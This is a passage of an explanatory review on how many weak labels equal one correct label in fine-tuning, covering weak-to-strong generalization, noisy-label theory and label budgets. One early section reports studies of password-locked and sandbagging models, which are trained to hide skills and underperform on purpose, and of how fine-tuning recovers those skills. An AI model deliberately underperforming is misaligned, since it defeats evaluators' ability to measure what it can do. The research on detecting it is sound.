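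More recent models can improve greatly with even fewer labels, though larger models don't always do better. *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 models on classifying plots from quantum computer calibration, with up to five labeled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44.4% with no examples to 84.7% with five, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B rose from 49.2% to 81.5%. All five Qwen3.5 models peaked at one example and then declined, and the largest had the lowest peak. The models that improved may have already learned something about such plots in training, or they may have matched each new plot to the example it most resembled.

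### Curves for abilities known to be present

A performance curve is easier to interpret next to one for an ability that the model certainly has. To make such comparisons possible, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid skills that a model already had. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they fine-tuned the locked model on demonstrations without the password and counted how many it took to restore the skill. The locked model's score with the password was the benchmark for full recovery.

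On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. This fits the bit counts in the previous section, since a choice among four options carries at most two bits. So a model can fully have an ability and still need hundreds of labels to show it, if each label carries little information.

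They also tried demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, which were often wrong. However many of these demonstrations the students saw, they ended up better than Llama 7B but below the level they reached with the password. In this case, the errors lowered the plateau.

As a check, they fine-tuned locked models on answers from the same weak model that those models had been trained to imitate when they were locked. These answers should have added nothing new, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the early rise in a curve may therefore come from training itself, whatever the labels are.

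Password-locked models probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The lock is added by light fine-tuning to hide a skill the researchers had deliberately strengthened, and a naturally hidden skill may be less salient. In a toy version of the setup, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked after training.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with models built to be hard to detect. One demonstration of a task again restored full performance on it. But models with nothing hidden sometimes improved too, so a large gain from one example did not show that a model was locked. The team also used more labels than the one demonstration, because they trained for many passes and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation itself, using its gold answers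 as validation labels.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill the model already has. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning recovered much less of a password-locked skill than five examples in the prompt did. If performance stays flat as labels are added, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

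### Facts the model half knew

The password-locked experiments do not include a matching group of skills that the model lacks. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, compared single facts that a model had latent knowledge of with facts that it lacked. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the identifiers of 800 medical terms from a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that fact, even if its usual answer was wrong, because a lucky guess at a seven-digit code is unlikely.

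The model learned the half-known facts in 2.9 passes through the data on average, and the others in 11.4. After 20 passes it had learned 98.4% of the half-known facts and 69.7% of the others. It needed one pass for the half-known facts it had got right in at least 10% of samples, and 3.4 passes for those it had got right less often.

This is good evidence that existing knowledge speeds up learning. But speed was measured in training passes, and every fact had its own labels throughout, so the result doesn't show how many labels either kind of fact needs. The model still learned more than two-thirds of the facts for which it had no detectable prior knowledge.

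The difference between facts and general rules matters more for interpreting curves. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue and tested it on others. After training, the model correctly answered only 5.8% of the unseen terms it had initially got wrong, and it was more likely to improve on terms it had half known. Training on some identifiers teaches the model almost nothing about the rest, so a curve measured on unseen facts of this kind stays nearly flat unless the model already has the answers.

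Mallen and Belrose make the converse argument about their own tasks. After training on a few dozen or a few hundred labeled questions, the student often answered new, unrelated questions with some success. A label on a chemistry question can't supply the answer to a history question, so the student must have had the history answer already. This argument is stronger than one based only on how steeply performance rises, because it depends on what the labels could have taught.

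### Other causes of a steep curve

Some rules are so easy that a model can learn them from very few examples. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models to nearly 100%, whether or not they were hiding anything. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. In the arithmetic experiment, the model with no pretraining also improved quickly.

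A model may learn even a fairly complicated procedure from fewer examples than one would expect. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) taught Qwen3.5-9B-Base to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of words. Its success rate rose from 0.2% to 66.3% after training on several thousand worked solutions, each seen once. When it was trained instead on a few hundred solutions, each repeated about eight times, it reached 37.9%. The model presumably knew ordinary multiplication, so the skill was not entirely new. Even so, the result weakens the claim that an ability must be latent if 1,000 solutions are enough to produce it. A thousand worked solutions contain far more information than a thousand yes-or-no labels, so they can teach the model more.

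Learning the answer format can look like learning the task. Suppose a model answers four-option questions in full sentences, but the scoring program accepts only a letter, so the model scores 0%. Once it learns from ten examples to reply with a letter, its score rises to 25%, even if it picks letters at random.

Sheikh tested for this effect in a model whose accuracy on math problems had fallen from 95% to 59% after unrelated training. Five updates on worked math solutions closed 98% of the gap to a comparison model that had kept its accuracy. In a separate run, Sheikh trained the same weakened model on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, and 20 updates closed the gap by just as much. The model still had its mathematical ability, and training only needed to restore its habit of reasoning. A similar control for weak labels would keep the answer format but remove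 the labels' information about the task.

The model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. A few labels could then be enough to elicit memorised answers, and the curve would be steep even if the model couldn't answer new questions of the same kind. MMLU had been public for years when Mallen and Belrose used it, and their argument from unrelated questions doesn't rule out memorisation. Testing the model on questions written after its pretraining data was collected would rule it out.

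## How many weak labels is one correct label worth?

A label-efficiency curve shows how much the student improves with more labels of one kind. People buying labels often also have to choose between kinds, such as 100 answers checked by a physicist or 1,000 checked by someone with no physics training. To choose well, they need an exchange rate, which is the number of weak labels that improve the student as much as one gold label.

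If the weak supervisor's errors are random, a short calculation gives the number of weak labels worth one correct label, and experimental results roughly match it. But most weak labels in current research come from models, and no single number applies to those labels.

### The rate for random errors

Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so that the uncertainty about the correct label is one bit. A gold label removes all of it. A weak label that is wrong with probability η leaves some uncertainty, because the correct label may still be the other one. The amount left is

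H(η) = −η log2 η − (1 − η) log2(1 − η)

The mutual information between a weak label and the correct label is 1 − H(η) bits, where η is the weak label's error rate and H is the binary entropy. A correct label supplies 1 bit, so it is worth 1 / (1 − H(η)) weak labels. With 20% errors, H(η) is 0.72, so each weak label supplies 0.28 bits and a correct label is worth 3.6 weak labels.

| Accuracy of weak labels | Bits per weak label | Weak labels per gold label | Angluin and Laird's factor |
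|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 | 25 |

The last column gives 1/(1 − 2η)², the factor by which random errors multiply the number of labels in Angluin and Laird's bound. The two estimates come from different arguments, but they never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. In both, raising a supervisor's accuracy from 60% to 70%, near the bottom of the range, makes each of its labels about four times as valuable.

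The table assumes that the student has no idea of the answer. A pretrained student usually has some idea, which makes weak labels worth less relative to gold ones. Suppose the student is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. A gold label then supplies 0.47 bits and an 80%-accurate weak label only 0.10, so one gold label is worth 4.5 weak labels instead of 3.6. For a student that is 99% sure, it is worth 6.8. Most of the weak labels that contradict such a student are wrong. Even at 90%, the student is right in 69% of the disagreements.

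### Two checks on handwritten digits

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) estimated how many noisy labels one correct label is worth and checked the estimate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They replaced 80% of the training labels with random wrong digits. With ten classes, a correct label carries 3.32 bits of information and a label from this noisy set carries 0.064, so a correct label should be worth about 52 noisy ones. By their calculation, 60,000 noisy labels should equal 1,148 correct ones. In the experiment, about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar test error.

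About 12,000 of the 60,000 labels were correct, but they were worth only as much as 1,000 labels known to be correct, because nothing in the training data distinguished them from the wrong ones. The network still misclassified only 8.2% of test images, compared with 1.0% after training on correct labels. Guan and colleagues note that a network can be more accurate than the labels it learns from in this way only if the errors in those labels are random.

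*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides data for a second check. The researchers diluted correctly labeled MNIST images with randomly labeled ones. With ten random labels for each correct one, their network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed 10,000. The two training sets had 22,000 and 510,000 labels in total, a 23-fold difference. By the mutual-information formula, they are worth about 360 and 290 clean labels, so the formula accounts for most of the difference in size.

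Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular digits, such as the ones a network most easily confuses. This made little difference as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. But the errors depended only on which digit an image showed, not on what that image looked like.

### Why the rate fails for labels made by a model

A model's errors depend on the input. When the errors follow a rule, as with the supervisor that labeled confident-sounding answers correct, more labels only strengthen the evidence for that rule.

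Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this by splitting the expected error of a trained classifier into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Here P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the labeller's version of it, and P̂ is what the classifier learns. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. More weak labels shrink the second term by bringing the classifier closer to the labeller, but they don't change the first term, which depends only on how far the labeller is from the truth. Once the second term is small, adding any number of weak labels helps less than adding one gold label.

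The first term varies a lot. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort product descriptions into categories. It reached 96.3% accuracy with gold labels, 92.7% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter model and 66.1% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. On film reviews, its accuracy was 93% to 94% with all three kinds of label.

Lu and Smith call the first term irreducible, but that is true only if the student ends up imitating its labels. The weak-to-strong experiments show that a student with a strong pretrained prior can become more accurate than its supervisor.

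The random-error rate can be far off, as a recent experiment shows. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, trained four small language models to recognise posts that describe a specific security threat. They had 1,497 gold labels, on which two experts had agreed, and 11,451 weak labels from Llama-3.3-70B, which was about 90% accurate. If Llama's errors had been random, its labels would have been worth about 6,100 gold ones. But all four models did better when trained on the 1,497 gold labels than on the weak ones, by 1.1 to 2.3 points of F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed threats. The models trained on weak labels were 91% to 92% accurate, close to Llama's accuracy.

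Labels from a model are also limited by what the model has learned. A supervisor computes each label from the input and its own weights, and the weights contain only what it learned from pretraining and its own gold labels. Labeling more inputs produces more of the supervisor's predictions, but it doesn't give the supervisor any new information about the correct labels.

Mallen and Belrose, for example, fine-tuned their supervisors on 8,000 gold labels, then used them to label up to 50,500 new examples. If those labels were 80% accurate, 50,500 of them would be worth 14,000 gold labels at the random-error rate, 6,000 more than the supervisor was trained on. Pretraining might account for the excess. But the same supervisor could label a million examples without learning anything new, and at the same rate those labels would be worth 278,000 gold labels.

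This limit applies to the information in the labels, and a training method may extract only part of that information. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) started with 500 pairs of chatbot replies in which a person had marked the better reply. They fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to the student's internal activations on these pairs. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained the student on those. All the information in the 50,000 labels came from the 500 gold labels and the student itself.

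Even so, four of the five students did better this way than after training directly on the 500 gold labels, according to a language model that compared their replies. The largest student, Qwen 3 14B, won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct method more gold labels to see when it would catch up. They report that it did so between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for every student, but in their results the direct method was already ahead at 1,000 for Gemma 3 4B.

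This is probably because 500 labels were enough to find the preference in the student's activations, but not enough to change how it wrote. The 50,000 probe labels provided the extra training. The number of weak labels worth one gold label therefore depends partly on how well the alternative method uses its gold labels.

### Choosing labels on a fixed budget

If one gold label were always worth the same number of weak labels, it would be best to buy only one kind of label, whatever the budget. If weak labels cost a tenth as much as gold ones, a buyer should choose weak labels when one gold label is worth fewer than ten of them, and gold labels otherwise. At that price, weak labels with random errors would be the better purchase whenever their accuracy was above 68%.

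Mallen and Belrose tested how the best mixture of weak and gold labels changes with the budget. They usually used Llama-3 8B as the student and Qwen-1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a gold label and $0.10 for a weak one. For each budget, they tried different mixtures, fine-tuning the student on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones. They stopped each stage at the student's best validation score and counted the validation labels against the budget.

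They averaged the results over five yes-or-no tasks, made from multiple-choice questions about commonsense, science and reading comprehension, and found three regimes:

- **Quantity-dominant, up to $64.** The whole budget should go on weak labels, because it cannot buy enough labels of either kind to finish training the student.
- **Mixed, from $256 to just under $1,024.** The budget can buy enough weak labels but not enough gold ones, and the best result comes from using both.
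- **Quality-dominant, from $1,024.** The budget can buy enough gold labels, and weak labels no longer help.

They also compared several training methods on three of the tasks (HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA). The table gives the best accuracy for each budget and, in parentheses, the share of labels that were weak.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then gold | 60% (1.0) | 70% (1.0) | 77% (0.9) | 82% (0.3) | 87% (0.0) |
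| Same, with two examples in the prompt | 63% (1.0) | 75% (1.0) | 77% (0.9) | 84% (0.3) | 88% (0.0) |
| Same as first row, with gold labels where the student is least sure | 60% (1.0) | 70% (1.0) | 79% (0.9) | 82% (0.9) | 87% (0.0) |
| Same as first row, with a confidence term | 59% (1.0) | 69% (1.0) | 76% (0.9) | 82% (0.9) | 86% (0.0) |
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 58% (1.0) | 58% (1.0) | 58% (1.0) | 58% (1.0) | 58% (1.0) |

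The shares are percentages of the labels bought, not of the money spent. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were weak (roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones), but the weak labels used only about half of the budget.

In the table, the simplest method still did best with 30% weak labels at $1,025, a budget that should be past the last threshold, in the quality-dominant regime. The difference in tasks may explain the mismatch. It is also smaller than it looks, because the weak labels took up only about 4% of the budget. Two other methods reached the same 82% accuracy with 90% weak labels, so accuracy at this budget doesn't seem to depend much on the mixture.

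These results limit how many weak labels one gold label can be worth. It must be worth fewer than ten where buying only weak labels is best, and more than ten where buying only gold labels is best. The number therefore rises as the student improves. An untrained student can learn roughly what the task is from labels that are right most of the time. Later, a growing share of its remaining mistakes are ones the supervisor also makes, and only gold labels can correct those.

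Part of the early value of weak labels comes from the setup, since even poor labels can help fit the student's new output layer. With a $65 budget, adding two weakly labeled examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, which was most of what the student would have gained from four times the budget. Mallen and Belrose found that label quality made little difference in the prompt but mattered a lot in fine-tuning.

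The thresholds also depend on the models. When the supervisor was the larger Qwen-1.5 4B, weak labels alone did better and mixtures had less of an advantage. With a larger student, gold labels become more valuable relative to weak ones. On MMLU, where the weak labels were 70.2% accurate, GPT-4o-mini did so well with the minimum of ten gold labels that Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

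None of these budgets includes the 8,000 gold labels that trained the supervisor. At $1 each, they would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model stands in for a cheap human labeller, but someone who planned to train a small model and use its labels would need to include their cost.

### Training on the validation labels

Before language models became common labellers, researchers often got weak labels from hand-written rules, such as one that marks any review containing "terrible" as negative. Many papers proposed ways to train on such labels despite their errors, and some reported results close to those from training on gold labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) argued that these methods owed their success to gold labels that the papers did not count as training data.

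Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on weak labels, testing five methods on eight datasets. When they replaced the correct validation labels with weak ones, or used no validation labels and chose the settings at random, the trained models barely outperformed the rules that had produced the weak labels.

Validation matters so much because RoBERTa, like some students in the weak-to-strong experiments, began to imitate the errors in its labels later in training, and checking it against gold labels shows when to stop. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words, instead of 100 billion, imitated the errors sooner, and the 1-million-word version struggled to outperform the rules at any stage.

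Zhu and colleagues then compared COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, with ordinary fine-tuning on the gold labels COSINE used for validation. With fewer than five gold labels per class, COSINE did better. With ten per class, fine-tuning on gold labels alone beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On two datasets about relations between words or chemicals, it needed 10 to 20 per class. The hardest case was OntoNotes, where the task is to find names in text and fine-tuning needed 400 gold-labeled sentences to beat COSINE.

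One of the three text datasets is Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, so ten gold labels per class is 20 in total. Training the student on those 20 labels helped it more than training it on 30,000 weak labels and using the 20 for validation. This is partly because validation makes poor use of labels. Choosing the best of 64 saved versions of a model uses at most six bits of information, however many labels are used.

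Training on both kinds of label worked better still when gold labels were scarce. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on weak labels and then on gold ones, as Mallen and Belrose later did. This simple method matched or beat the more complicated ones. But with 50 gold labels per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, the weak labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. The most useful gold labels were those that contradicted the weak ones. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the gold labels agreed with the weak labels.

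*Stronger Than You Think* replied that the datasets were too easy. It confirmed that fewer than 200 gold labels were enough to match the weak labels on four of six existing tasks. Matching them took more than 1,000 gold labels on two new tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31. On ChemProt, where the task is to identify how a chemical and a protein are related, improving the rules that produce the weak labels raised the number of gold labels needed from about 800 to about 1,600.

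The ChemProt results allow an estimate of how many weak labels one gold label is worth. With 100 gold labels, the student reached 50.4% accuracy, and first training it on the weak labels raised this to 62.5%. With gold labels alone, it needed between 250 and 300 to reach 62.5%. The weak labels were therefore worth 150 to 200 additional gold labels, and about the same for a student that started with 200 or 400. The rules labeled roughly 10,000 training examples with 63% accuracy, so one gold label was worth about 50 to 70 weak ones. If the errors had been random and the ten classes equally common, one gold label would have been worth 2.8 weak ones.

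Even at this rate, weak labels could be worth using, because writing a rule takes the same effort whether it labels a hundred examples or a million. Zhu and colleagues object that writing good rules takes someone who understands the subject and can program, and that such a person might label a few hundred examples by hand in less time.

### Does the result hold for larger students?

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. A larger student needs fewer gold labels, which favours training on gold labels alone. It is also less affected by errors in weak labels, as Zhu and colleagues' comparison of pretraining suggests.

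The finding that weak labels fail without gold validation probably doesn't apply here. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter student on weak labels for two passes through the data, with the same settings on every dataset. The student beat its supervisor in all six comparisons, though in one by only a point. The settings came from OpenAI's earlier weak-to-strong experiments on similar tasks, so OpenAI may have used gold labels to choose them.

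Lang and colleagues also found that some weak labels did harm. They trained the student to predict which questions it could answer correctly, and on those questions they replaced the weak labels with the student's own answers. They also adjusted the remaining weak labels to agree better with the labels of similar questions. Accuracy on science questions rose from 88.1% to 90.6%, and gains on the other two datasets were similar. But they used gold labels from a different dataset to train the student to predict which questions it could answer, and a fair comparison would count those labels.

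The advantage of a few gold labels over many weak ones seems more likely to hold, at least where the student already has the knowledge it needs. The best evidence is still GPT-4o-mini's result with ten labels, which is a single case on a familiar benchmark. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) found something similar for synthetic data, in which a model writes the inputs as well as the labels. On eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data did little harm, but replacing the last 10% severely reduced performance. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained only on synthetic data, and matching that gain required at least ten times as much extra synthetic data.

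For human preferences, however, labels from models did as well as or better than labels from people in two studies. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared the two at equal cost, with human labels priced at $1.00 to $1.60 each. Model labels gave better results at small budgets. At larger budgets, human labels caught up on helpfulness but not on summarization. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 66.7% on average after training on a much smaller model's preference labels and 65.7% after training on human ones. It scored 70.0% when trained on only the 30% of labels that the smaller model was most confident about.

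Preferences may be a special case, because the human labels are themselves unreliable. Galatolo and Beloucif report that annotators agree only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot replies that they and the study of confident labels used. A small model trained on such labels can average out some of the annotators' random errors, so its labels may be more consistent than the ones it learned from. The limit on what a supervisor's labels can contain still holds, because the model has learned from many annotators at once.

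Price can also matter more than any other factor. Kurniawan and colleagues paid less than $0.70 for all of their weak labels, including the tests they ran to choose a labeller. The same money would buy perhaps a minute or two of an expert's time, so at equal cost the weak labels would have easily outperformed expert labels. But choosing the labeller also took 400 of the gold labels, which would have made up most of the cost of the weak-label approach.

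### A fair comparison

Anyone deciding whether to use weak labels can test the options by training the same student on a few gold labels, on many weak labels, and on a mixture, all at the same total cost. At Mallen and Belrose's prices, $600 buys 600 gold labels, 6,000 weak labels, or a mixture such as 300 gold and 3,000 weak. The student given the mixture should train on the weak labels first, then on the gold ones. When Kurniawan and colleagues combined both kinds in one training set, three of their four students did worse than with gold labels alone, perhaps because the weak labels outnumbered the gold ones by almost eight to one.

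The cost has to include every gold label that influences the result. If the weak-label student uses 100 gold labels to decide when to stop training, the remaining budget pays for only 5,000 weak labels. If training the supervisor took 400 gold labels, the remaining budget pays for 2,000 weak labels, or 1,000 if the student also uses the 100 validation labels. The final test set is the same for every student, so it can stay out of the budget as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions of a model.

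The comparison should include a no-label baseline and cover several budgets, since the best mixture of weak and correct labels changes with the budget. The number of weak labels that one correct label is worth may differ between two supervisors with the same accuracy. A 2026 theorem gives conditions under which weak labels improve on correct labels alone.

The results also show how many weak labels one gold label is worth on the task. Suppose the student with 300 gold and 3,000 weak labels does as well as it would have done with 450 gold labels alone. The 3,000 weak labels then helped as much as 150 extra gold labels would have, so one gold label is worth 20 weak ones. The weak labels cost $300, and the 150 gold labels would have cost $150.

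## Why do equally accurate weak labels add different amounts?

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce students of very different quality, because a student copies some errors and not others. Random flips and errors that follow a simple rule are the two extremes, and most real errors fall between them. The share of an error that a student copies is easiest to work out when the labels are numbers instead of yes or no.

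### Copied and filtered errors

Suppose the task is to score essays, and a model's risk is the average squared difference between its scores and the correct ones. Let f be the correct scores, g the weak supervisor's scores, and e = g − f the supervisor's errors. The student has a fixed set of features from pretraining, such as an essay's length, and fine-tuning only finds a weight for each feature. With enough weak labels, the student's scores, s, are the weighted sum of features closest to g.

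Assume for now that some weighted sum gives exactly the correct scores. The supervisor's errors then split into two parts:

e = c + r

The copied part, c, is the weighted sum of features closest to e. The filtered part, r, is the rest of e, which no feature helps to predict. Since g = f + c + r, the closest the student can get to g is s = f + c. The student's error is therefore c, and its disagreement with the supervisor, g − s, is r.

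The average product of c and r is zero, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

average of e² = average of c² + average of r²

The left side is the supervisor's risk and the average of c² is the student's risk, so the student improves on its supervisor by the average of r². Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) call this quantity the misfit in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved that the improvement is at least as large as the misfit if the student's possible outputs form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two possible outputs is also possible. In their experiments, the two were almost equal. Measuring the misfit requires no gold labels because it compares the student only with its supervisor.

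For example, suppose half of the essays are long and half are short, and half of each group have an even number of words. Supervisor A scores long essays 1 point too high and short ones 1 point too low. It also adds 2 points when the word count is even and subtracts 2 when it is odd. Supervisor B makes the same two errors with the amounts swapped, 2 points for length and 1 for an even or odd word count. Each supervisor has a risk of 2² + 1² = 5.

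The student has a feature for length but none for odd and even word counts. It copies only the 1-point error when trained on A's labels, for a risk of 1, and the 2-point error when trained on B's, for a risk of 4. If its no-label baseline has a risk of 6, A's labels reduce the risk by 5 and B's by only 2. A student with a feature for odd and even word counts but none for length would do better with B's labels, so neither supervisor's labels are better for every student.

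Ignoring something that matters is also an error. If B ignores originality, a student that can recognise originality learns to give it no weight. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds this in an analysis of linear regression, where the student learns to discard what the supervisor misses, even when it could have learned that information.

Large students beat small supervisors, even though the essay model, taken literally, implies that a student with a feature for everything would copy every error. They probably succeed in part because training ends before they have learned to use all their features. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, the student copies errors in full along the directions it has learned and suppresses them elsewhere. It also helps if the student and supervisor have different features. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*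 (2026) describes earlier work in which the student inherits the supervisor's random error only along directions that both models represent.

### When the student can't represent the truth

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that the student could score every essay correctly. Let A be the risk that would remain even with unlimited gold labels. Then

student's risk = A + average of c²

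improvement over supervisor = average of r² − A

If A is 2, the students in the essay example have risks of 3 and 6, and the second is worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues also add an error term to their bound for a student that can't quite represent the truth. This term grows with the square root of A.

These formulas hold for a student that fits its labels as closely as its features allow. For students whose training limits this fit, for instance by stopping early or penalising large weights, Li and Cai's formula has an extra term, because errors in the labels can offset errors caused by the training method. For example, if the correct answer is 1 and training makes each prediction half its label, a gold label of 1 produces a prediction of 0.5, while a weak label of 2 produces the correct prediction.

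### Why the supervisors' own errors are not enough

Li and Cai prove that even knowing exactly each supervisor's risk and how much the supervisors' errors overlap leaves the student's risk almost entirely undetermined. If a supervisor has a risk of 5, the student's risk could be anything from A to A + 5, provided there are enough directions both inside and outside the student's representation. Giving the most weight to supervisors that are accurate and make different mistakes, as forecasters do when they combine predictions, therefore may not produce the best student.

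The proof treats errors as vectors. Risks and overlaps determine the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Rotating all the vectors together preserves these lengths and angles but changes how much of each vector lies in the part of the space that the student can represent.

Weighting supervisors by accuracy can therefore be a serious mistake. Following Li and Cai's construction, suppose one supervisor has an average squared copied error of 0.01 and an average squared filtered error of 99. For another supervisor, these are 1 and 0.01, and the two supervisors' errors are unrelated. Accuracy weighting gives the second supervisor 99% of the weight, which leaves the student's risk 0.98 above its minimum, A. Giving the first supervisor 99% of the weight reduces this excess to 0.01, even though the first supervisor's own risk is almost a hundred times higher than the second's.

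Averaging supervisors' scores can also make the labels more accurate without helping the student. If two supervisors both overrate long essays, but one favours even word counts and the other favours odd ones, averaging cancels the errors caused by the even and odd preferences. The student gains nothing because it was already ignoring those errors.

### Two worlds that look the same without gold labels

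The calculations so far have used the correct scores to work out each error. Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabeled data can't replace those scores, by constructing two worlds that look identical without gold labels.

Each input has three features, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The correct label is u/2 + v in the first world and −u/2 − v in the second.

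| World | Supervisor | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| First | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

Both worlds have the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. The misfit is 1 in every row, but the improvement is either −1 or 3. The misfit doesn't predict the improvement here because the student can't represent v, which is part of the truth.

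The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. Without gold labels, the safest choice is to weight the two supervisors equally, which makes the risk 0.25 higher than the best mixture's in either world. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not what error they share.

With at least three supervisors, if each one's errors are unrelated to the predictions of students trained on the others, the best weights depend on only one unknown number. But unlabeled data can't show whether that assumption holds.

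### How many gold labels settle the choice?

A few gold labels can be enough, because they only have to decide between students that the weak labels have already trained. Li and Cai show that with n gold labels, the expected extra risk from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v²d / n

Here v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the gold labels, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. If there are five supervisors and v² = 1, then 400 gold labels keep the expected extra risk to 0.01 or less. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features in the student. In the worst case, any method needs this many labels, up to a constant factor.

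Gold labels can also be used to test whether a student will beat its supervisor at all. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many gold labels. Testing more supervisors at once also takes more labels, but the number grows slowly. In Li and Cai's simulations, it rose from 175 labels for two unrelated supervisors to 749 for 256 of them, with a 10% chance of at least one wrong conclusion.

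They also ask when using weak and gold labels together beats every method that uses only the gold ones. Suppose the student can represent the truth, the inputs are Gaussian, and the gold labels contain random noise with variance σ². The combination wins if

R + (σ² + R)k / (n − k − 1) < σ²D / n

R, on the left, is the risk of the best mixture of weakly trained students, and k is again at most the number of supervisors minus one. D, on the right, is roughly the number of features whose weights a student would have to learn from the gold labels alone. Weak labels therefore help most when there are few gold labels, the task depends on many features, and the best mixture has low risk.

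For example, take five supervisors (k = 4), σ² = 1 and R = 0.1. The task depends on 200 features, whose true weights have mean zero and variance 0.05.

| Gold labels | Risk with gold labels only, at least | Risk with weak and gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.667 | 0.146 |
| 1,000 | 0.196 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

The combination is guaranteed to do better up to about 1,900 gold labels. After that, it stays near 0.1, because the gold labels only set the supervisors' weights. Mallen and Belrose saw a similar reversal at large budgets, but their students trained on the gold labels after the weak ones, which could correct the remaining errors. Li and Cai's result doesn't cover that method.

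### What linearity and squared loss leave out

All of these formulas assume that the student fits weights to fixed features. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so the errors the student can copy may change during training. Training on two supervisors' labels together might also produce a student that no mixture of two separately trained students could match. The formulas also fail if the researcher chooses new training settings for each set of labels, as is common.

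Squared loss is a limitation because most weak labels in this field are yes or no, and researchers usually measure accuracy. A copied error can raise the squared error without changing the accuracy. Li and Cai cite work that extends the misfit result to other kinds of loss, but their own results cover only squared loss.

Their experiments are all simulations. In one simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. They don't establish how often real supervisors resemble the second case. The main conclusion, that the value of labels depends on which errors the student copies, will probably hold for language models, though the numbers may differ.

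*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model closer to selection. The student draws on several hidden concepts to answer, and its only fault is that it uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor has the right proportions but gives biased answers within each concept. A student trained on the weak labels keeps some error no matter how many labels it is trained on.

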